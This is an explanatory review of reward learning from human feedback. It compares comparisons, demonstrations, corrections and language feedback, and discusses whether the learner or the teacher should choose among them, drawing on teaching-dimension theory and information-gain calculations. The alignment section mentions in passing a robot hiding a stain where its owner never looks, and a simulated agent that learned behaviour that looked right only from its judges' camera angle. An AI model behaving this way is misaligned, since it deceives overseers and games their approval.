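# Who should choose the form of feedback, the learner or the teacher

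## The forms of feedback and the choices to be made about them

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do and say, so nobody has to write the full goal as code. Written goals are easy to get wrong because a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) may handle every case its designer thought of but fail on others, and a system trained to score highly will tend to find those failures. Human feedback provides evidence about the goal during training. Researchers have used it to train robots and game-playing programs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now a standard step in making large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

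A person (the teacher) can give feedback to a system (the learner) by showing it how to do a task, picking the better of two attempts, repairing a faulty attempt, or explaining in words what went wrong. The teacher can choose the form of feedback, the learner can request the form it calculates to be most useful, or they can share the decision. The choice matters because people's time is expensive and some forms take more of it than others.

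### A robot, a room and a rug

A household robot might need to get from the door of a living room to the far side, with a pale rug in between. It can already steer, but it lacks information about how much its owner values reaching the far side, whether the owner wants it to keep off the rug, and how bad a stain would be. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents nearly the same task as a small grid and works out which reward functions remain possible after each piece of feedback.

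In a comparison, the owner sees two routes and picks one. If both end at the far side and only one crosses the rug, picking the other rules out every reward function that favors crossing the rug. It reveals nothing about the far side, because both routes get there. The owner needs no skill at driving robots and only has to watch, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rate as the least demanding kind of involvement. However, each answer carries little information, and a learner with few answers may mistake an accidental difference between the routes for the reason behind the choice. The answer also depends on which routes are offered. If both are equally bad, the owner cannot show what a good one would look like. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop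 Machine Learning*, illustrate this problem with a robot that offers two poor ways to grip an object.

A demonstration rules out more possible rewards. The owner drives the robot round the rug to the far side instead of stopping short, crossing the rug or clipping its edge. In the grid version, this eliminates rewards that favour the rug, count the far side as bad, or favour dirt. But the owner has to be able to do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. An owner who habitually cuts across the rug may still want the robot to go round. Even a perfect demonstration can leave the owner's motive unclear, since a wide detour could reflect a dislike of dirt or a fear of hitting the lamp.

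To give a correction, the owner lets the robot set off on its own and pushes it aside as it nears the rug. Jeon and colleagues found that this gives almost the same information as the demonstration, except about the far side, because every corrected route still ends there. A correction takes less effort than a full demonstration, though the owner must watch for the right moment and know which way to push. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a version in which the person moves things in the scene instead of touching the robot, as the owner might by dragging the rug out of the way.

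Language feedback can apply beyond the current situation. "Avoid the rug" covers tomorrow's route as well as today's. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a household robot wets a carpet with its mop. Its owner can complain about that incident or set a rule for every time the robot carries a mop. Speaking is easy for most people, but the learner has to work out which routes fit the words, and the words rarely specify how strictly they apply. For instance, "Avoid the rug" leaves unclear whether the robot may clip a corner of the rug to get round a toddler.

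Many experiments use a simpler form, approval, in which the person gives a single attempt a thumbs up or down. Approval is quick to give but hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise and punish relative to what they expected, so a thumbs down may only mean that the robot did worse than usual.

There is no standard list of forms of feedback. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, including whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes, whether the feedback concerns one behaviour or several, and whether the person has seen the behaviour. They also name seven qualities that good feedback should have, from expressiveness and ease for the person to informativeness for the model. Cui and colleagues use four categories: showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025)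 defines six. The schemes differ on borderline cases such as corrections, which Cui and colleagues class as evaluating, along with critiques, and Metz and colleagues class as instruction, along with demonstrations. So two experiments that each let someone "choose the form" may offer options that have little in common.

### When, about what, and in what form

Besides the form of feedback, the owner or the robot must choose when it happens and what it is about, such as a particular route, a corner of the rug, or a different room. Studies often change two of these at once, which makes it hard to know which change produced the result.

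Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an experiment that nearly isolates the timing of feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and judged, by thumbs up or down, whether it kept enough distance from others. One group could open the feedback panel whenever they liked, while for the other it popped up at every third crate. The prompted group gave more feedback (9.2 responses per person against 5.2), and more of it was positive (93% against 78%). But the self-timed responses corresponded much more closely to how safe people later reported feeling.

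The result favours leaving the timing to the teacher, with some reservations. The prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs up. It also followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment did not test a learner that chooses intelligently when to ask. The analysis also left out another four participants who gave no feedback, which is the obvious risk when feedback is voluntary.

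Researchers have studied what to request feedback on far more than what form the feedback should take. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about, usually those it is most uncertain about. Kaufmann and colleagues tabulate about twenty studies of how to select queries in RLHF, nearly all of which fix the form beforehand, most often as a comparison. They discuss how to select the form in a few paragraphs. Much of the evidence about who should direct teaching therefore concerns the choice of examples, and it applies to the choice of form only by analogy. A learner may be good at choosing which two routes to compare without being able to tell when to request a demonstration instead.

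The learner, the teacher or both can make any of these decisions. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) and *Interactive Training* (2025) both sort the field by who has control. The system has control in active learning, human experts have it in machine teaching, and interactive machine learning falls somewhere in between. "Machine teaching" also has a more mathematical sense, the study of how a well-informed teacher would pick the smallest set of lessons that works. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that, for reward learning, this theory has dealt mainly with demonstrations, while work that mixes several forms of feedback has mostly taken the learner's perspective. There is therefore the least theory about the case where the teacher picks the form.

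The learner and the teacher can also share the choice, in what is called a mixed-initiative arrangement. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), two-thirds of the time experts followed the learner's suggestions about what to compare, and otherwise they used their own judgement. In seven of ten sessions, this produced better behaviour than ordinary pairwise comparison did in the same number of minutes. The improvement cannot be attributed to sharing the choice, because the two conditions also had different interfaces and the sample was too small for statistical significance.

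In practice, the engineer who builds the interface often chooses the form of feedback. If a robot comes with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, neither its owner nor the robot can choose another form.

### Feedback as a choice among options

To compare the forms, or to let a learner calculate which one to request, researchers need a common account of what a piece of feedback means. Jeon and colleagues supplied the one that most later work uses. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have seen. Each option stands for some behaviour by the robot, and the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour scores higher on the reward function in their head. In symbols, the probability of choosing option c is

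P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′, including c itself. The forms differ only in their options and in the behaviour behind each option.

| Form | Options | Behaviour behind each option | What the choice implies if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The route itself | It scores at least as high as the other route |
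| Demonstration | Every route the person could have taken | The route itself | It scores at least as high as every other route |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly through the new point | It scores at least as high as the result of any other push |
| Instruction | Every sentence the learner can interpret | All routes that fit the sentence, each equally likely | On average they score at least as high as the routes behind any other sentence |

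The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect consistency. Suppose the clean route is worth one point more to the owner than the route over the rug. The owner then picks the clean route 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. The learner uses the same formula to infer the owner's preference from a choice. If it began undecided between "the clean route is a point better" and "the rug route is a point better", seeing the owner pick the clean route once makes it 73% confident in the first hypothesis if it assumes a β of 1, and 95% confident if it assumes a β of 3. A learner that assumes too high a β will therefore treat a mistaken choice as stronger evidence than it is.

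The formula is convenient, but it can also be justified. Jeon and colleagues assume that people settle for options that are good enough, which fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the exponential one adds the least further information. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

Treating an instruction as a choice among possible instructions also prevents some misunderstandings. A robot told to "avoid the rug" could obey by never leaving the doorway. But an owner who wanted it to stay there could have said so. Because the owner chose a different instruction, the robot can infer that the owner meant something else.

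The weak point is the option set. The options are visible in a comparison, but in the other forms the modeller has to guess which ones the person had in mind, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. For corrections, the table follows Jeon and colleagues and treats a push as preferred to every other possible push. Larian and colleagues, who use the same formula six years later, treat the corrected route as preferred only to the robot's original one. The same push therefore carries much more information under one reading than under the other, so a learner that ranks forms by expected information gain (the expected drop in its uncertainty) could rank corrections differently depending on which reading its programmer chose.

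β causes trouble as well. It can differ between forms and between people, and it may drift as they tire. Which form is most informative depends on it, yet Kaufmann and colleagues note that no practical method for estimating it exists for most tasks. They also report a more basic objection from psychology: people often construct their preferences while answering, so the form of the question can shape the answer. The formula assumes a stable reward function in the person's head, waiting for someone to read it out.

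The model implies that when the teacher chooses the form of feedback, the choice is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava whose teacher could either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, the teacher switched the robot off. A learner that took the unused option into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch-off. The learner loses this evidence if it chooses the form itself. However, the evidence is useful only if people choose forms sensibly. When the simulated teacher chose the form at random, a learner that assumed the choice was sensible ended up behaving markedly worse.

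### Measuring success and effort

Studies of reward learning mostly measure success by regret, the gap between the scores of the learned behaviour and the best possible behaviour on the true reward function. Jeon and colleagues computed average and worst-case regret in grid worlds that the learner had not been taught in. Testing in new environments matters because even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, as Larian and colleagues proved. A robot that makes no mistakes in the living room may therefore still make them in the hall.

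Another approach measures the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe measures that ignore differences with no effect on behaviour, such as doubling every score. Both approaches need a true reward function to compare with. Simulations have one built in, and in some experiments with people, researchers create one by assigning a goal. In an actual home, researchers have only the owner's opinion, which they collect through ratings or by having people inspect the behaviour. Metz and colleagues remark that a true reward function might not exist where the judgement is subjective or inconsistent.

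*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that the eight participants in its study frequently gave different ratings to behaviours with similar scores on the task's official reward. The paper interprets this as a sign that people cared about something the official reward left out, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern.

Effort is harder to measure than success. Studies usually measure it by counting queries or answers. When Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback, the most common measure of people's feedback was the number of data points, which eight studies reported. Trust and perceived safety appeared in one study each.

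The number of queries is a poor substitute for hours, because queries differ in how much the learner gets from them and in how long they take. When Larian and colleagues gave a learner five queries of each form, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions most, since each one implies many inequalities and a comparison implies only one. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed them most. If the owner needs 20 seconds to compare two clips and four minutes to drive the robot round the rug, an hour is enough for 180 comparisons or 15 demonstrations, and a chart that plots results against the number of queries doesn't show that twelvefold difference.

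Even studies that measure time can mislead if they compare time per answer instead of total time. Coroiu and colleagues concluded that prompting people yielded more feedback without extra effort, because neither reported workload nor average time per prompt differed credibly between the groups. But the prompted group answered about 1.8 times as often, so with similar time per answer, its members spent roughly 1.8 times as long giving feedback. The fairest design fixes the total time, as *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* did with seven three-minute rounds for each tool.

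Time is also an incomplete measure, since ten minutes of steering a robot arm may tire a person more than ten minutes of watching clips. Researchers try to measure this workload with questionnaires, most often the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Cui and colleagues warn that such self-reports vary greatly from person to person. They thought the field had no measure of the burden on the teacher that worked for all forms of feedback, and that researchers could not compare the forms using benchmarks built on stored data or simulated experts either.

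These measures capture only part of what it means for the robot to be aligned with the people it serves. Regret compares behaviour with a single reward function, but people in a household may disagree about the rug. Jeon and colleagues leave open how to combine such views, and whether a designer should be able to overrule the user when safety is at stake. The teacher's approval is also an incomplete measure, because people can only judge what they notice. An owner who never looks under the sofa would approve of a robot that hides the stain there. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a simulated agent that learned behaviour that looked right only from its human judges' camera angle.

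## Theory: how many examples a good teacher or a good questioner needs

The oldest mathematical work on who should direct teaching keeps the form of feedback fixed. The teacher almost always answers yes or no about a single case, and theorists count how many cases the learner needs when they are chosen at random, by the learner, or by the teacher. These counts give an upper bound on how many cases a teacher's knowledge can save the learner.

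### A threshold on a line

Suppose the household robot has to learn how close to the rug it may pass. The owner has a minimum distance in mind, somewhere between zero and one metre, and calls each pass "fine" or "too close". The robot's error, ε, is the share of distances it would misjudge.

If the passes come at random distances, the robot needs about 1/ε of them, or about a hundred for an error of one centimetre in the metre, because only passes near the owner's limit help to narrow it down. A robot that picks its own distances can use binary search. It tries 50 centimetres, gets "fine", and rules out every limit above that. It then tries 25, gets "too close", and looks between the two. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, so the robot needs about log₂(1/ε) answers, or seven for a centimetre. An owner who knows that the limit is 43 centimetres can teach it with two examples, by showing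 that 42.5 is too close and 43.5 is fine. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) points out that the teacher needs two examples however small the error has to be. For millimetre precision, the number of random passes rises to about a thousand and the number of binary search answers to ten.

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) explains the difference. A questioner has to explore to find the boundary, while a teacher can guide the learner straight to it. The teacher may give examples but may not tell the learner the answer, since otherwise the owner would just say "stay 43 centimetres away". The theory therefore compares ways of choosing examples and leaves out direct instruction, the form of feedback many owners would try first.

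With binary search, questioning is almost as good as teaching for a threshold, but thresholds are unusually easy. Suppose instead that the robot is allowed to vacuum only during one unbroken stretch of the day, possibly as short as 15 minutes. It might have to ask about nearly all of the day's 96 quarter-hours before it gets a yes. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that for intervals like this a questioner needs on the order of 1/ε answers, even if it can ask about any point, which is no better than learning from random examples. The owner can teach the interval with four examples: the first and last permitted moments, and a moment just outside each.

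The number of answers a learner needs also depends on which questions it may ask. Wang and Dughmi consider rules that divide a plane with a straight line. A learner that can ask only about points in a given collection may need on the order of 1/ε answers, because the points could lie on a curve where a line can separate any one of them from the rest. A learner that can make up its own points needs only about log(1/ε) answers. However, made-up cases can look unnatural to the person judging them.

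### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the standard measure of how hard something is to teach. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other rule the learner considers possible. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest such sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

td(C) = max over c in C of min over τ in T(c) of |τ|,

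where C is the set of possible rules, T(c) is the set of teaching sequences for rule c, and |τ| is the length of sequence τ. The sequence has to work for any learner that keeps only rules consistent with the examples. This stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code beforehand, in which the first example might simply stand for the name of the rule.

Goldman and Kearns used this definition to prove that, however well a learner chooses its questions, it never needs fewer of them than the best teacher needs examples. Once only one rule fits the answers, the learner's questions and answers form a teaching sequence. A teacher who knew the rule could have presented the same list without being asked, and might have found a shorter one. The proof guarantees this only for the best possible teacher.

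A learner can need far more questions than a teacher needs examples. If one mug out of a hundred is the owner's favourite, a robot that asks about one mug at a time may need 99 questions, while the owner can point to the right one. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) gives the general result that, with n objects, the learner may need n − 1 questions but the teacher needs only one positive example. The learner has to choose a question before it knows the answer, and in the worst case a yes-or-no answer leaves at least half of the possibilities open. The teacher already knows the label, so it can pick an example that eliminates nearly all of them. Wang and Dughmi found a similar gap for a class of continuous functions made of four straight pieces. Two well-chosen labels can determine the labels of any finite set of points, but the number of questions a learner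 needs grows as a power of 1/ε.

The teacher loses the advantage in the mug problem if the owner may have no favourite. The teacher could say "none of them" in a second, but teaching it by example means rejecting all hundred mugs. Goldman and Kearns showed that such a class of rules is as hard to teach as any class of its size can be, and that dropping the rule "none of them" lowers its teaching dimension to one.

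### Six features and a toy house

In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) compared the three ways of choosing examples on a task that people can also teach. Each object has a top piece and a bottom piece, each with a shape, a colour and a size. Each of these six features has two possible values, so there are 2⁶ = 64 objects. The learner has to find a conjunction, a rule that requires certain values and ignores the other features. A rule can require either value of a feature or ignore that feature, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. For example, the rule HOUSE requires a pink triangle on top and a square at the bottom.

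For random examples they used a standard formula,

m ≥ (1/ε) × (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For six features, an error of at most 0.10 and a 95% chance of success, it gives 96 examples. That is more than the number of objects, which shows how cautious the formula is. It gives a number that is always enough, even if the same few objects keep turning up, so a typical learner would manage with fewer. On the other hand, 96 random examples guarantee only an approximately correct rule, while a teaching sequence identifies the rule exactly.

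A learner that asks about objects needs between 10 and 64 answers to be sure of finding any rule. It needs at least 10 because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 rules, and there are more possible rules than that. It needs at most 64 because that covers every object. If all six features matter, only one of the 64 objects fits the rule, and the learner faces the mug problem again.

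Optimal teaching takes min(r + 2, n + 1) examples, where r of the n features matter. Goldman and Kearns proved this and gave a procedure that achieves it. For HOUSE, r is three, so the sequence has five examples.

| Step | Example | Label | Rules left | Who could choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pink triangle on a square | Yes | 64 | Teacher |
| 2 | The same object with top size, bottom colour and bottom size all reversed | Yes | 8 | Teacher |
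| 3 | The first object with the other top colour | No | 4 | Either |
| 4 | The first object with the other top shape | No | 2 | Either |
| 5 | The first object with the other bottom shape | No | 1 | Either |

After the first example, each feature is either required at the value shown or ignored, which leaves 2⁶ rules. The second example proves that the three reversed features don't matter. Each "no" then proves that one of the remaining features matters. If all six features matter, there is nothing to reverse in step 2, so the sequence has one yes and six noes, which is why the count never exceeds seven.

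The learner can take over steps 3 to 5 without any loss, because each of them halves the number of rules and no yes-or-no question can guarantee more than that. The teacher's knowledge helps only in the first two steps, which cut the rules from 729 to 64 and then to 8. A learner that tried step 2 by itself would be taking a risk, because if it reversed three features at once and got a no, it couldn't tell which of them mattered.

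Given one positive example, the learner can reverse one feature at a time and finish in six questions. No method of questioning is guaranteed to take fewer, since narrowing 64 rules to one takes six halvings. Cakmak and Thomaz propose that the teacher give the first two examples and the learner ask for the rest, which keeps the total at the optimal five. This split also suits human teachers. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments, people usually began with a positive example unprompted but lost track of the negative examples that changed one feature at a time.

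A theorem in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* also suggests that much of a teacher's value comes at the start. Under one measure of contrast, a teacher who adds a contrasting example to every answer saves at most two examples compared with a learner who first requests a positive and a negative example and then asks ordinary questions.

### When both sides choose throughout

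In the HOUSE split, the teacher chooses first, then the learner. The theory gets harder when the two choices interact at every step.

In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that chooses every question and a teacher that can only answer. They found that the truthful answer isn't always the most helpful one. Suppose the learner is searching a row of options for the best one and asks about a poor option on the way to it. A truthful "no" may send the learner in the wrong direction, while a false "yes" draws it closer.

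They simulated a search for a target word among 100 words, in which the learner asked up to 30 times whether a word was relevant. Teachers who planned one step ahead got better results than teachers who passed on the true relevance, and the results improved again when the learner took the planning into account. But a learner that expected a planning teacher and got a plain one did much worse than a learner that took plain answers at face value. A learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher avoided most of this risk. In a small study, ten students and researchers also got better results with this learner than with the one that assumed plain answers. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how systems learn from people's corrections to images, also warns, based on this line of work, that a learner that misjudges how its teacher behaves can lose the whole benefit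 of modelling the teacher.

Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, studied a setup in which the learner asks about a case, and the teacher answers and adds an example of their own. If the teacher is optimal and free to pick any example, the added examples help or at least do no harm, because the teacher can always pick the cases the learner would have asked about anyway. They also proved that the total number of examples, including the learner's questions, is at most twice the length of the optimal teaching sequence. The teacher can ignore the questions and work through that sequence one example at a time, so the questions at most double the count.

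Finding the optimal examples to add is computationally hard, so Wang and colleagues turned to a greedy teacher, who always adds the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses. Pairing this teacher with a learner that asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly can increase the number of examples needed. They construct a case with five possible examples in which the learner needs three alone but four with the teacher's help. The teacher's first addition rules out the most hypotheses at that moment but leaves a set that takes two more examples to resolve, whereas the learner's own second question would have left a set that takes only one.

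This result depends on whether one counts labels or rounds. The four examples take two rounds of question and answer, while the learner alone takes three. If waiting between rounds matters more than the number of labels, the greedy teacher does help.

The failure also seems to be uncommon when the teacher can choose freely. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with images of wasps and weevils and of butterflies and moths, the unrestricted greedy teacher gave the lowest average cost with every learner tested, and it helped most when the learner's own questions were poor. When the teacher had to pick from a small set of examples tied to the learner's question, the examples mostly repeated what the answer had already shown, and the teacher and learner together usually did worse than the learner alone.

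With corrections, the learner shows what it would do, and the teacher decides which mistake to point out. The theoretical version is the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and gets back a case that the rule gets wrong. If the robot brings the wrong mug, the owner can reject it, which leaves 99 candidates, or point to the right one, which leaves one. Both responses are valid counterexamples, but the robot could need as many as 99 corrections of the first kind and only one of the second. Classical theory assumes that the learner gets the least helpful counterexample. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) relaxes that assumption and cites earlier work on counterexamples that a teacher picks to be as helpful as possible.

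### What the counts leave out

All of these counts treat labels as equally expensive, whoever chose the example. In practice, thinking up a good example usually takes longer than answering a question. Suppose it takes the teacher 30 seconds to compose an example of HOUSE and five seconds to answer a question. These times are invented, but they change the ranking:

| Arrangement | Examples composed | Questions answered | Time |
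|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses everything | 5 | 0 | 150 seconds |
| Teacher chooses two, then learner asks | 2 | 3 | 75 seconds |
| Teacher chooses one, then learner asks | 1 | 6 | 60 seconds |
| Learner asks from the start | 0 | 10 to 64 | 50 to 320 seconds |

The optimal sequence takes more than twice as long as one good example followed by questions. The second composed example saves the learner one question for each feature that doesn't matter, so it saves time overall only if composing it takes less time than answering those questions. Here it saves three answers, or 15 seconds, but takes 30 seconds to compose. With 100 features of which three matter, it would save 97 answers, or about eight minutes. A learner that already knew that few features mattered could test them in batches, which would reduce the saving. When some examples take more effort than others, Wang and colleagues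 suggest choosing the one that eliminates the most hypotheses per unit of effort. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* likewise balances the teacher's effort against the learner's remaining error.

Composing examples can also be hard for a computer. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the set cover problem. Each example rules out some wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, though choosing examples greedily comes within a logarithmic factor of the shortest sequence. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the problem remains NP-hard for a natural class of rules that combine two straight boundaries. For another class, the shortest teaching sequences can be exponentially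 long.

The teacher also has to know the target exactly. An owner may recognise a pass that is too close without being able to say that the limit is 43 centimetres. Such an owner can still answer the questions in a binary search but cannot produce the two ideal examples. The learner's questions then help to find out what the owner wants.

The basic results assume that every answer is correct, but even an owner who can answer may make mistakes. One wrong answer early in a binary search sends the learner into the wrong half permanently, unless it checks the answer. The best examples make errors more likely, because both the teacher and the questioner concentrate on cases near the boundary. Under the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to every form of feedback, people's answers approach random as the options approach equal value. For example, a person may be perfectly reliable about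 whether 10 centimetres is too close but quite unreliable about 42.5.

Under the teaching dimension, the teacher must also know which rules the learner considers possible, but not which algorithm it uses. If the robot's cameras cannot distinguish the rug from the floor, no examples about the rug will work. Examples also cannot convey some facts about the rule. Goldman and Kearns note that when a rule has several alternative conditions joined by "or", examples can force the learner to add conditions but can never prove that there are no more, so the learner has to be told how many there are.

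More ambitious teaching methods depend on the learner's algorithm and its current state. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) considers a teacher who cannot see that state and has to quiz the learner. In nearly every case where a fully informed teacher could teach exponentially fast, the quizzing teacher could too, even counting the quiz questions. The exception was when the learner's answers only partly revealed its state and the teacher could only rescale examples from a fixed pool.

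### From examples to forms

None of these theorems covers who should choose between a demonstration and a comparison, but the argument about the best teacher extends to that choice. If a learner requests one demonstration and two comparisons, a perfect teacher with the same options could have given the same three pieces of feedback unasked. So a perfect teacher who chooses the form never needs more pieces of feedback than a learner who chooses it. The teacher's choice can still take more hours, because the teacher has to work out what to give, and a real teacher may not know what the learner is missing.

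A wider choice of forms can also make up for much of what the questioner lacks. The robot needs 99 questions to find the favourite mug if it can only ask "is it this one?", but only one if it can ask "which one is it?" The first question requests approval, and the second requests something close to a demonstration. Much of the teacher's advantage in the mug and HOUSE examples comes from being able to supply a positive case. A learner that can request one gets most of the same benefit, though the teacher still has to find it.

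A verbal estimate can narrow the search in a similar way. An owner who says "about 40 centimetres, give or take five" narrows the range from a metre to ten centimetres, so the robot can find the limit to within a centimetre in four questions instead of seven. The algorithm in *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022) similarly starts from a hypothesis the teacher supplies, and the learner then asks for labels to rule out candidates.

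Larian and colleagues come closest to a theory of teaching with several forms of feedback. Their simulated teacher knows the true reward function and the layout of every training environment. It picks environments first and then items of feedback within them, each time choosing the one that adds the most new constraints on the reward. With this teacher, demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and emergency stops each reduced regret in unseen environments to zero or nearly zero. The teacher keeps adding items until it has covered every constraint, so a weaker form of feedback may need more material. In a grid world with lava, emergency stops required 12 environments on average, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

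When Larian and colleagues instead picked the same number of items at random, the form of feedback mattered much more. In the lava world, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops because two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, while the stops clustered just before it. An experiment that compares forms of feedback using randomly chosen items may therefore rank comparisons low because the pairs were uninformative.

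## Theory: how to calculate which form to ask for

Unlike a good teacher, a learner doesn't know the answer, but it can estimate how much it would learn from each form of feedback before it asks. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it choose the form this way instead of following a fixed routine or leaving the choice to the person. But their model also provides the best formal argument for leaving the choice to the person, because the form someone picks is evidence of what they want.

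### The learner's rule

The learner starts with a belief, which is a list of reward functions the teacher might have in mind and a probability for each. For each possible query, it uses the choice formula to predict how likely each answer would be under each reward function. The expected information gain of the query is the learner's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the answer. Uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit, and four make two.

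Calculated directly, this would require the learner to work out a new belief for every possible answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use Bayes' rule to get an equivalent expression that needs only the current belief and the predicted answers:

gain(q) = Σ b(r) × Σ P(a | r) × log₂( P(a | r) / P(a) ),

where b(r) is the current probability of reward function r, the first sum runs over reward functions and the second over the possible answers a to query q. P(a | r) is the chance of an answer if r is the true reward function, and P(a) is its chance averaged over the whole belief. If an answer is equally likely under every reward function, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and the answer teaches the learner nothing.

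For each form of feedback, the learner finds the query with the highest gain, such as the most informative pair of routes to compare or the most informative starting point for a demonstration. It divides each query's gain by the time the teacher needs to answer it, then asks the query with the highest result. Jeon and colleagues left the teacher's time out of the rule and remarked that adding it is straightforward. Calculating the gain requires a sum over the teacher's possible answers, which is easy for comparisons because they have only two. There are far too many possible demonstrations to sum over, so Ghosal and colleagues sampled a few for each reward function.

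An older method, volume removal, picks the question that should eliminate the largest share of the candidate reward functions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) replaced it with information gain, partly because information gain accounts for how well the person can answer. If two routes are so alike that the owner would choose between them at random, regardless of their preferences, the predicted gain is zero and the learner asks something else.

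### Four reward functions and a stopwatch

In an invented example, the household robot has to learn whether its owner minds it crossing the rug and whether the owner minds it passing close to the lamp. That makes four possible reward functions, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for each, so it has two bits of uncertainty. A demonstration takes the owner 60 seconds. A comparison between two routes that differ only in whether they cross the rug takes 10 seconds and splits the four reward functions in half.

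If the owner never errs, each reward function leads to a different demonstration. The route the owner drives had a probability of 1 under the true reward function and 1/4 on average, so the demonstration gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The answer to the comparison had a probability of 1 under the true reward function and 1/2 on average, so it gives 1 bit. The demonstration is therefore twice as informative, but comparisons give 6 bits a minute, while demonstrations give 2. Two comparisons, one about the rug and one about the lamp, take 20 seconds and are enough to identify the true reward function.

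Now suppose the controls are awkward, so the owner drives the right route with probability 0.4 and each of the three wrong routes with probability 0.2. Driving the right route gives log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits. Driving a wrong one gives log₂(0.2/0.25), or −0.32 bits, because it makes the robot less confident in the right route. The average, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, is 0.08 bits. If the owner answers 90% of comparisons correctly, the same calculation gives 0.53 bits per comparison.

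| Query | Correct | Gain | Time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, perfect owner | 100% | 2 bits | 60 seconds | 2 bits |
| Comparison, perfect owner | 100% | 1 bit | 10 seconds | 6 bits |
| Demonstration, awkward controls | 40% | 0.08 bits | 60 seconds | 0.08 bits |
| Comparison, occasional mistakes | 90% | 0.53 bits | 10 seconds | 3.2 bits |

When answers can contain errors, a comparison is more informative than a demonstration even per answer, and about forty times as informative per minute. If the robot asks each of its two questions twice and gets consistent answers, it will be about 98% sure of the right reward function after 40 seconds, compared with 40% after one demonstration.

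The example favors the comparison by making the owner better at comparing than at driving. Suppose instead that β, the rationality coefficient, is the same for both forms, and that the right option is always worth one point more than each alternative. At the β that produces 40% correct demonstrations (0.69), the owner gets 67% of comparisons right, and the two forms give almost the same information, 0.078 bits for the demonstration and 0.082 for the comparison. The demonstration loses its two-to-one lead because it has three wrong routes, while a comparison has only one wrong answer.

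### When demonstrations win

Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in a grid world with coloured tiles. They gave the simulated teacher the same β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, and calculated the gain from the best query in each form. Demonstrations were the most informative form when β was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when it was low.

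Ghosal and colleagues explain the reversal with a toy model. A demonstrator can choose from a few behaviours that reveal a lot about the goal and a larger number of bland ones that are acceptable but reveal little. A noisy demonstrator usually picks a bland one because there are more of them. A comparison can leave those out and offer only two revealing behaviours. But the learner has to guess which revealing pair is relevant, and a comparison about the lamp is wasted on an owner who cares only about the rug. Demonstrations therefore do better when many things might matter and the person is reliable. In the version they plotted, demonstrations overtook comparisons at a β of about 1. When only one thing might matter, comparisons do better at every β.

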